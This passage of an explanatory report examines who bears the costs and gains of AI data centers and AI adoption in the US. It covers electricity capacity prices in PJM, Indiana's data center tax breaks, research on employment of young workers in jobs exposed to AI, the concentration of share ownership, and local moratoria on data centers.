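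Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did. Verasight's figure of 40% who would consider signing a petition against a data center may also overstate how many would sign. The Gardners' 500 signatures look more impressive by this standard, even if some passersby signed without reading much.

When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. With roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up could have missed a difference of a few points. Participants had also read a fictional speech only once, while residents near a proposed data center may hear the arguments at public meetings for months.

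## Who pays for data centers' electricity and tax breaks

In Quinnipiac's poll, opponents of data centers chose electricity costs as a reason more often than water or noise. Bart Snyder worried about the price of the electricity he uses to grind his cattle feed. Data centers have raised bills in some parts of the country and may have lowered them in others. The effect depends on how much spare capacity a region has and how its regulators divide the costs.

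### How a data center changes a household's bill

In regions with a wholesale electricity market, the grid operator uses the cheapest power plants first and pays every plant it uses the price of the most expensive one needed at that moment. A data center draws power day and night, so the operator has to run more expensive plants more often, which raises the price of energy for everyone.

Some grid operators also pay for capacity, which is a commitment by a power plant's owner to have the plant available in a future year. They buy it at auction, and here too the last bid accepted sets the price for all. Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity and the auction price is $100 per unit, so the total is $10,000. Data centers then add five units of demand, and the last bid needed to meet it is $150 per unit. The total rises to $15,750. The data centers pay $750 of that, and the existing customers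 pay $5,000 more than before for the same 100 units. The extra money goes to the owners of power plants.

A data center may also need new power lines. Utilities recover the cost from customers over decades, along with a profit for shareholders. For large regional lines, the grid operator first divides the cost among utilities, sometimes across several states.

State regulators then decide the total a utility may collect and how much of it should come from households, small businesses and industry. They usually look at each group's share of peak demand, its energy use and its number of customers. Households pay part of the cost of a new power line if regulators split it among the groups by peak demand, but nothing if regulators charge it to the data center alone.

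Extra demand can also lower prices, because many of a utility's costs stay the same however much electricity it sells. A utility's average price is its total costs divided by the amount of electricity it sells, so a data center lowers the average if it adds less cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) than the current average price. For example, a utility with costs of $900 million a year that sells 10 million MWh charges $90 per MWh on average. If a data center buys another 2 million MWh and the utility can supply it from spare plants for $60 million more, mostly for fuel, the average falls to $80. If the utility instead has to spend $300 million more a year on new plants and lines, the average rises to $100.

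### Why national and regional studies disagree

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared changes in electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024 and found evidence that higher electricity use can lower prices. A 10% increase in a state's electricity use was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or roughly $5 a month for a typical household. This is a correlation, and it comes from years when many utilities still had spare capacity.

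Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy was less reassuring in a 2026 commentary that drew on newer work by the same laboratory and consultancy. It concluded that growing demand was accelerating other causes of higher prices, such as storm damage and wildfire costs, and adding new ones.

The strongest evidence that data centers raise bills comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C. An independent company, Monitoring Analytics, checks PJM's markets for problems. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) calls data centers "the primary reason" for high capacity prices. The company calculated what each auction would have cost without data centers, and estimated that they added $29.4 billion over four auctions, according to Utility Dive (2026). The table's figures all come from Monitoring Analytics, with those for the first auction reported by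 RTO Insider and those for the latest, held in July 2026, reported by Utility Dive.

| Year covered (June to May) | Total capacity cost | Due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The falling share is misleading, because PJM has capped the price since the second auction. Without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cost about $29.7 billion, according to POWER Magazine. Without data centers, it would have cost about $10.1 billion, so data centers would have accounted for roughly two thirds of the uncapped total.

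Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centers that developers had not built but might open in time. If developers cancel some of them, customers will still have paid the higher price. The monitor's calculation also takes the supply of power plants as given. If nobody had expected a data center boom, some old plants might have closed, and capacity would have cost more than the calculation assumes.

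These findings are compatible with Berkeley Lab's, because its data end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. PJM had also run short of spare capacity by then, so each unit of new demand cost much more than before.

Data centers are only one reason power in PJM has become more expensive. The wholesale cost rose by $27.15 per MWh in 2025, to $82.67, and higher energy prices accounted for more of the increase than capacity costs did. Monitoring Analytics attributed well over half of the rise in energy prices to fuel and related supplies.

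### One household's bill in PJM

From January through July 2026, data centers added $10.48 to the cost of each megawatt-hour (MWh) of wholesale power in PJM through capacity charges alone. For a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (0.9 MWh) a month, close to the national average, that comes to $9.43 a month, or about $113 over a year at that rate.

The auction results yield nearly the same figure. Five months of the $9.3 billion for 2025/26 and two months of the $7.3 billion for 2026/27 add up to $5.1 billion. PJM's customers used about 487 million MWh in those seven months, so the cost was just under $10.50 per MWh.

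The household's total wholesale cost was about $105 a month, up from $72 in the same months of 2025. The data centers' capacity charge could account for at most 28% of that increase, and the actual share is lower because customers had already begun paying the charge in June 2025.

The $9.43 figure is an average. Capacity charges depend on demand at the busiest hours, when households run their air conditioners, so many households pay more per MWh than a factory with steady demand. The estimate fits best in states such as Maryland and New Jersey, where utilities buy their power. A utility that owns its plants can be less affected by the auction.

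It also leaves out power lines and data centers' effect on energy prices. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's residential utility customers as the state's People's Counsel, told PJM's annual meeting that recent grid plans included $22 billion of projects, overwhelmingly for data center growth. He said Maryland customers will pay $1.6 billion toward them over ten years, although the state has few data centers. That is about $26 a year per resident, and businesses would pay some of it. Lapp's office has filed a federal complaint to change how PJM divides these costs, so his estimate comes from one side of a dispute.

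Forecasts for later years are much higher. The consulting firm ICF estimated that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030 (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, Associated Press). In 2024, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that data centers were paying their share of costs under existing rates. But it projected that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Bills can rise even when a state divides current costs fairly, because new plants are expensive.

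### Indiana's rules for large electricity users

The PJM estimate does not apply to the Snyders. Utilities in most of Indiana, including the northwest, belong to a different grid operator, MISO. Indiana Michigan Power, which serves parts of northern and eastern Indiana, does belong to PJM.

In February 2025, Indiana regulators approved special terms for Indiana Michigan Power's largest new customers. A customer that wants 70 megawatts or more at one site must sign a contract for at least 12 years and pay for at least 80% of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. The Citizens Action Coalition, the state's utility consumer counselor, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all agreed to the terms. The terms protect households if a data center closes early, but some risk remains because a gas plant can take 30 years to pay off.

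Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), the main electric utility in northwest Indiana, has a separate affiliate, GenCo, supply power for data centers. This is meant to keep the cost off other customers' bills. NIPSCO expects its deal with Amazon to save those customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

Consumer advocates doubt that such promises will hold. Inskeep (2026) sets out the Citizens Action Coalition's case in *Data Centers in Indiana and Surrounding States*. He acknowledges the utilities' argument that data centers help pay fixed costs, but warns of higher power prices, secret deals and plants that customers would have to pay for after a data center had left. In one of his examples, the US Department of Energy ordered NIPSCO to keep two old coal units open near Wheatfield, in the Snyders' part of the state, citing a surge in demand driven by AI data centers. Inskeep objects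 that existing customers have to pay for such orders, and GenCo cannot shield them from a federal order.

The amounts involved could become very large. In one scenario from the State Utility Forecasting Group, which makes projections for Indiana's regulators, data centers raise the state's electricity use by about 90% by 2035, though Inskeep notes that the outlook is highly uncertain. Contracts like Indiana Michigan Power's will matter a great deal if utilities build for that much demand and it never arrives.

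### The sales tax exemption

Indiana exempts qualifying data centers from its 7% sales tax on equipment and energy. The exemption lasts up to 25 years for an investment of less than $750 million and up to 50 years for a larger one, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Indiana EDC Announces Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Program* (2025). Because operators replace their servers every few years, the equipment exemption is worth far more than a one-time exemption would be. Inskeep estimates that a 1,000-megawatt data center could save $1.7 billion in sales tax on electricity alone over 50 years, or $34 million a year.

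*Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026) puts the state's total exemption since 2019 at $825 million. Indiana collected $10.6 billion in sales tax in fiscal 2025 (Indiana Legislative Services Agency, *Fiscal Impact Statement*, 2026), so the exemption has averaged roughly 1% of that amount per year. The annual cost was probably much higher than average in recent years, as construction sped up.

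The estimate that Indiana gave up $825 million in tax revenue comes from a study that the Indiana Finance Authority wrote with the state's economic development corporation, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *State report details $825M in data center tax breaks* (2026). Lawmakers had ordered the study to find out what the tax incentives achieve. Officials could not determine the industry's overall effect on public finances, and Beck and Cassel (2026), in *Indiana is offering millions in data center tax breaks*, also found that the study lacked the evidence to do so.

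Georgia's experience suggests that the cost of tax breaks can grow quickly. In May 2025 the state expected to waive $327 million in the coming fiscal year, and eight months later it raised the estimate to $2.5 billion, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Indiana estimated in an earlier report that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others would buy between $2.2 billion and $13.2 billion of tax-exempt equipment. The tax on that would be about $150 million to $900 million, according to WFYI's *Data center tax breaks could leave Indiana $2.2 billion short* (2025). The $2.2 billion in the headline is the lower estimate of purchases, not of lost tax.

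Some dispute that the exemption is a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that states rightly exempt most business equipment from sales tax and that data centers should get the same treatment. Economists generally agree that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, because a tax on machinery ends up hidden in the price of the product. Indiana already exempts machinery used directly in manufacturing. Even if the exemption is sound tax policy, it leaves the state with less to spend than taxing the same purchases would.

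Indiana's actual loss depends on how many data centers would have come without the tax break. If a company would otherwise have built elsewhere, Indiana would never have collected tax on its servers. Companies choose a site for its cheap energy and land and ask for subsidies late in the process, according to Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a group that opposes such tax breaks. She was speaking to Mirror Indy, the nonprofit newsroom that wrote the article on WFYI's site.

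University of Georgia researchers estimated that 30% of Georgia's data centers were built there because of the tax exemption, and that the tax forgone in fiscal 2025 was $474.2 million, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). If the other 70% bought a proportional share of the equipment, about $332 million of the benefit went to companies that would have built in Georgia without the exemption.

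Governors or governors-elect in all four states bordering Indiana have paused their states' tax exemptions for data centers or supported cutting them back, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As neighboring states sour on data centers, will Indiana cash in?*. If this leaves Indiana with less competition, the state could attract more data centers, or it could no longer need such a generous exemption to attract them.

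### Local taxes and jobs

The industry points to the taxes it does pay. A study commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, its national lobbying group, credited the industry's expansion in Indiana with over $327 million in taxes for the state and its localities in 2023, News From The States reported. Industry studies of this kind usually include taxes paid by suppliers and workers, some of whom would have had other jobs, so subtracting the exemption from that figure would not give the public's net gain.

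Counties can benefit even if the state does not, because a data center pays property tax unless local officials waive it. JLARC found that data centers supplied up to 31% of local revenue in Virginia localities with an established industry. Indiana counties may waive the tax on a building for up to ten years and may exempt the computers entirely, according to Inskeep. Two counties with identical data centers could therefore have very different school budgets. The legislature's fiscal analysts have questioned whether such local tax breaks work, although Republican lawmakers disputed their findings (Thorp, 2026, *Report finds tax abatements may not be effective. Republicans aren't so sure*).

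Indiana lawmakers also passed a bill in 2026 that would require some data centers to pay 1% of their electricity savings in exchange for sales tax breaks, Mirror Indy (2026) reported. If "savings" means the tax saved, Inskeep's 1,000-megawatt data center would pay $340,000 of the $34 million it saves each year.

Most data center jobs are in construction. JLARC estimated that a typical data center employs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months, and about 50 once it is running. In recent Indiana contracts, companies typically promise 8 to 50 permanent jobs, according to WFYI. Companies promise more at large campuses. In 2024, Amazon announced at least 1,000 jobs for its $11 billion campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. If half of that investment went to tax-exempt equipment, the state would forgo $385 million, or $385,000 per job, not counting taxes on replacement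 servers.

Electricians and pipefitters can still have years of steady work if companies keep building in the same region, though they may have to travel. The Georgia researchers credited the state's exemption with 28,350 jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break*. But the researchers could not publish official employment data and relied on company websites, press releases and industry representatives.

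*A Data Center Study* (2025), by an economist at Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research in Indiana, reached a much less favorable conclusion about Texas, which offers both sales and property tax breaks. It reported "almost no local economic effects" on employment and incomes. The two results can both be right, because a state can gain construction and supply jobs while little changes in the county that hosts the data center, particularly if the workers commute from elsewhere.

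### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

According to The Washington Times (2026), seven companies signed the White House's pledge in March 2026: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon. Trump writes in his proclamation that they "guarantee" that their data centers will not increase household electricity costs. They promise to pay for infrastructure and to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need.

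The pledge is voluntary, so its terms bind a company only when a contract or rate includes them. Indiana Michigan Power's rules for large customers included many of these terms a year before the pledge.

In PJM, a company may be unable to keep its promise even if it intends to. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that current rules make keeping it impossible because households and data centers buy capacity in the same auction. A data center can pay its own bill in full and still raise the price for everyone else. Bowring wants a separate auction in which data centers without their own power supply would sign 15-year contracts with new plants. PJM planned a one-time auction for September 2026 to cover its shortfall, but Monitoring Analytics warned that most proposals for it would leave other customers bearing some of the risk.

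On July 23, the White House announced nearly 200 more signers, including utilities, developers and governors. According to Boak, it said the pledge now covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Boak also notes that Trump had earlier described the pledge as "PR help". Guillén (2026) reported in *Trump expands data center power price pledge* that most Republican governors signed, while Democratic governors said nobody from the White House had contacted them. Indiana Michigan Power also signed and presented the pledge as a principle it already followed (White House, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, 2026).

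In September, the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 to pass a bill with a similar aim, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make users of 100 megawatts or more pay for the infrastructure they require (Center for Data Innovation, *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users*, 2026). The center, a technology policy think tank, wants the rule to cover factories and other large users too. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill mostly to reinforce what states were already doing, and thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterms (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026).

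### How much of the cost complaint holds up

The evidence that data centers raise household bills is strongest in the PJM grid region, where households already pay about $9 a month in capacity charges because of them. That estimate depends on a simulation of what would have happened without data centers. The increases of 15% to 40% by 2030 are forecasts that assume demand keeps growing quickly. In Indiana, the effect on bills will depend largely on contracts between utilities and data centers, and the effect on school budgets will depend largely on whether counties waive property taxes.

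These costs only partly fit the critics' shared grievance. A $9 charge does take a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, but the extra capacity payments go to power plant owners, and technology companies pay the higher price too. The sales tax exemption fits the grievance better because it directly lowers costs for some of the world's richest companies, and Indiana still cannot determine what its residents get in return.

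## Who gains and who loses income from AI

The critics share the view that AI is cutting jobs or pay, that the middle and working classes bear the losses, and that the gains go to a wealthy few. Data on share ownership largely support the last claim. Young people are getting fewer of the office jobs that AI can help with, possibly because of AI, but there is little sign of job losses across the whole economy, and most manual work is hardly exposed to AI.

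### Tech layoffs

Mickle cites the loss of 150,000 tech jobs from 2022 through 2025 and two announcements from the week before his article. According to the Miami Herald copy, Meta was cutting 10% of its workers, and Microsoft was offering buyouts to as many as 7% of its long-serving American staff. Mickle gives neither company's reasons. Employees can usually refuse a buyout, so Microsoft's 7% is an upper limit. A company may also cut staff to help pay for data centers, so people may lose their jobs because of spending on AI even if AI does none of their work.

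Mickle attributes the 150,000 figure to the Census Bureau but does not define a tech job, so the figure is hard to check. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) uses a broad definition, which includes some manufacturing, and puts about 5.6% of American workers in high-tech industries. That is roughly 9 million people, so a loss of 150,000 would be less than 2%. The share would be larger under a narrower definition.

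Some of these companies would probably have cut staff even without ChatGPT. The Economic Policy Institute found that tech employment had kept pace with the rest of the private sector from 2007 to 2019, then expanded sharply in the early 2020s. Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and a tax change that year stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs.

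Marc Andreessen, one of the main donors to Leading the Future, has called AI a scapegoat for the cuts and said that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do any of the jobs companies were eliminating. He has an interest in saying so, and "any" is surely an exaggeration. But AI probably explains little of the decline in 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were new and companies were undoing their pandemic hiring. It could explain more of the later cuts, though the total alone is not enough to determine how much.

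### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists call an occupation exposed to AI if a language model could do or speed up many of its tasks. The best-known study of what has happened in such occupations is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which uses payroll records from the company ADP. It reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

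The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month through June 2026, at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

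The 16% and 19% figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed their headline measure. By the new measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% about a year later. The older method still points in the same direction, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that its results have become more sensitive to technical choices.

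Companies have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Employment has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell most sharply in the states where people use AI most. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners' work, though those states also differ in other ways.

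Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. Leaving out technology companies or computer occupations hardly changed the result, so the end of the tech hiring boom cannot account for most of it. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also made little difference, although their measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

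Adjusting for education made much more difference. The youngest workers' employment fell 18 points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points more once the researchers adjusted for the share of workers with college degrees. It is hard to know which figure better measures AI's effect. If something else hurt college graduates after 2022, such as lost learning during the pandemic, the adjustment rightly removes it. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect.

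The pandemic also complicates the timing. Exposed jobs boomed in 2020 compared with other jobs, and have since lost about 30 points of relative employment. About 13 of those points only returned them to their 2018 and 2019 level. The other 17 took them below it, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

Government records show something similar. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each state and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, which would leave about nine of the 12 points to AI and other causes.

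### Why the Yale Budget Lab finds no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, and researchers from the Brookings Institution found little sign that AI was automating jobs on a large scale. They examined the mix of occupations across the whole labor market for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should have reduced the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, but that share barely changed, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, but the change began before ChatGPT's release.

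EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October 14, 2026, update again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

These results contradict the Stanford study less than they seem to, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses. In their data, total employment grew about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4%.

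The Yale method is also unlikely to detect what the Stanford researchers found. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% decline among those workers is therefore at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11, or 0.6% of all jobs. Even if AI caused the entire decline, the national mix of occupations would barely change. The Yale and Brookings researchers describe a similar limit, comparing their approach to an alarm that would detect a burning house but could miss a small fire on the stove.

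The data differ too. ADP's customers in the study are larger than typical American employers, and a young person who cannot get a job at one of them may find one at a small company outside the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the true gap in the survey could easily be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the results are nearly the same, with a gap of 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The Stanford result is therefore fairly solid for corporate office jobs but much less solid for young workers in general.

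### Graduates, unemployment claims and pay

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates should be struggling if companies are hiring fewer beginners, so the paper examined the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among these graduates also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two points to their unemployment rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

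Other research found clearer losses by looking at what people had studied. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rated each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually take. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, employment among new graduates with the most exposed majors initially fell 5 percentage points and earnings fell 13%, partly because some graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed, so this kind of harm would not appear in the unemployment rate. But it is not yet common enough to stand out among graduates as a whole. The Economic Policy Institute notes that recent graduates were more likely in 2017 than they are today to hold jobs that don't require a degree.

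*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims did rise among exposed workers with college degrees, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. In the September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was falling. But people must usually have lost a job to claim, so these records miss graduates who were never hired.

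Studies disagree about how AI affects pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, but their data did not include bonuses or company shares. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that highly exposed workers had become less likely than other workers to find or switch jobs. Because people often get their biggest raises by changing employers, this could eventually slow these workers' pay growth.

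The investment firm Apollo published the most pessimistic estimate. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 where workers used AI heavily, but no effect on employment. The quoted phrase could mean that raises slowed slightly, or that pay was 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, which is a much bigger loss. They seem to mean the second, because they put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary.

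Edlich and Slok also found larger losses among the lowest-paid quarter (10.7%) and service workers (24.3%), and no significant effect on top earners. If they are right, this is the best evidence for the critics' claim about class. But few low-paid service jobs involve heavy AI use, so the 24.3% figure probably depends on a small number of occupations. Other researchers should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

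### Office work and manual work

A language model can summarize a contract or write software, but it cannot do physical work such as mending a fence or lifting a patient. In the Stanford data, the most exposed occupations include software development, while the least exposed include manual labor for men, and cleaning and some health care jobs for women. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. This fits the polling, in which blue-collar workers were less worried about their own jobs than white-collar workers were.

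AI's direct threat to jobs therefore falls more on the middle class than on the working class, at least if "working class" means people who work with their hands. Bart Snyder's work with cattle is far less exposed to AI than an accountant's work. College graduates are still less likely to be unemployed overall. In October 2026, the unemployment rate was 2.6% for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree and 3.8% for those who had only finished high school, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

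But many exposed office jobs do not require a degree or pay especially well. Bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are all relatively exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked only at occupations with few college graduates, employment in exposed jobs lagged for workers up to age 30. They suggest that experience may protect these workers less than it protects graduates. Women are more exposed than men at every age, and young women's employment has fallen more steeply than young men's.

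So far, the clearest losses from AI are among young people hoping to become programmers and other professionals. The critics, who have in mind workers such as clerks and receptionists, are partly right about who loses. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared.

### Who owns the shares

The Federal Reserve estimates in its Distributional Financial Accounts that the wealthiest 10% of American households owned about 87% of all corporate shares and mutual funds held by households in 2025. The wealthiest 1% owned about half, and the bottom 50% owned about 1%.

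AI has driven much of the recent growth in share prices. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated in September 2025 that, since ChatGPT's release, AI-related companies had produced 75% of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. This figure overstates AI's contribution, because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also make money from other businesses.

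Suppose the AI shares that American households own rise in value by $1 trillion. If households own AI companies in the same proportions as other companies, and there are about 134 million households, the gain divides as follows:

| Households by wealth | Share of stocks | Gain | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50% | $500 billion | $370,000 |
| Next 9% | 37% | $370 billion | $31,000 |
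| Next 40% | 12% | $120 billion | $2,200 |
| Bottom 50% | 1% | $10 billion | $150 |

The top 10% of households would gain $870 billion, or about $65,000 each, more than 400 times the average gain in the bottom half. Many households in the bottom half own no shares and would gain nothing. If AI shares fell instead, the richest households would lose the most money, although other people could lose their jobs in a crash.

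These figures support the critics' view that AI's financial gains go mainly to the wealthy, but the wealthy are a broader group than "Silicon Valley's ultrawealthy." The top 10% is more than 13 million households, including many doctors, business owners and retired couples who have never worked in technology. Founders and early investors do have an advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held from 2022 through 2025 and most savers could not buy their shares directly while the companies' values rose sharply.

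The table understates how widely the gains are spread, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace pensions separately from directly owned shares. Its 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 54% of families had a retirement account, with a median balance of $87,000. If an account of that size were entirely in shares and AI raised the market by 10%, the family would gain $8,700. That is a substantial amount for most families, but 46% had no account. Workers with a traditional pension would also gain less, because their employer has promised them a fixed payment and a rising market mainly reduces what the employer must contribute to fund it.

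Labor's share of income, the part of businesses' output that goes to pay and benefits, would fall if AI were shifting income from workers to owners. Most of the rest goes to profits, interest and the replacement of equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor's share at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was about 63% in 2000, and most of the decline came before ChatGPT's release. Economists have blamed earlier automation, import competition and the growth of very large companies that need relatively few workers. AI may be adding to the decline, but the national figure does not show its effect separately from those of the older causes.

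### Cheaper services, productivity and new jobs

AI's defenders reply that profits are a poor measure of who benefits. Many people use chatbots for free, and the value they get does not count as anyone's income. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, who also led the payroll study, estimated that value by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Multiplied by 12 months and an estimated 82 million users, this comes to about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in revenue for four leading AI companies.

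That is nearly $1,200 a year per user, far more than the $150 that an average household in the bottom half would gain from a trillion-dollar rise in AI shares. It is the strongest evidence that ordinary people share in the benefits. But people surveyed may overstate what a service is worth to them, and the convenience of a chatbot isn't money they can spend on rent. The companies could also start charging more once people depend on the service.

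AI can also help less skilled workers the most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents improved much more than that, while the best agents gained little. The assistant had in effect learned from the best agents' conversations, and its suggestions passed their methods on to other agents.

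Across the economy, people who report benefiting from AI often hold senior jobs. In a Gallup poll from February 2026, about seven in ten leaders who used AI said it had made them more efficient, compared with just over half of other employees who used it and 45% of service workers who did, according to O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *‘I don’t need help’*. Higher productivity does not guarantee higher pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found average time savings of about 3%, but no significant effect on earnings or hours.

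Huang's claim that AI will create more jobs is harder to test, because new kinds of work take time to appear. Fairlie and Wu report that he has since called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and that Sam Altman had expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Radiologists are still a good example for Huang, since Brookings describes them as busier and better paid than ever. But much of the effect on jobs depends on how companies use AI. Brookings reports that about half of people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot were for help with their own work, while 77% of businesses' use through direct software connections was to automate tasks.

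AI could reduce or increase demand for the same kind of worker, including economists. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, estimates that about 10 people with AI could now do much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, a former council economist, says that AI tools he built for two federal offices helped increase demand for economists, according to EconoTimes.

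The national totals do not yet settle the argument. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4.0%, partly because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Huang's other prediction, that living will be more affordable, has not come true so far. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, though AI may have had little to do with either.

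Some manual workers are already gaining from the AI boom. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI, and construction added 8,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 101,000 new manufacturing jobs between December 2025 and October 2026, although not all of them were due to AI. These jobs do not depend on AI making anyone more productive, but many could disappear if companies stopped building data centers.

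## Moratoria, elections and the response in Washington

In 2026, hundreds of towns and counties passed moratoria, which are temporary legal halts, on applications to build data centers. A county board usually passes a moratorium because its zoning code has no rules for data centers, sometimes after residents object to a proposal and sometimes before any developer has made one. Staff then write the missing rules, and the moratorium ends on a fixed date or when the rules take effect. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) reports a median length of one year.

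Local moratoria have had different outcomes. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day pause after less than five weeks, when it created a zoning district for technology. Marshall County, Indiana, replaced a two-year pause with a permanent ban. On July 14, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year, S&P Global (2026) reported. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026).

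### How many places have paused data centers

Local governments don't report moratoria to any central office, so researchers and companies compile their own lists. Bommarito, a legal researcher, found 222 moratoria in 30 states by the end of April 2026. About 207 covered data centers, and the rest covered solar farms, batteries and similar projects. Of the moratoria with a recorded date, 59 were from 2025 and 130 were from the first four months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose more than sixfold. The real increase may be somewhat smaller, because the list includes proposed measures, which tend to be recent.

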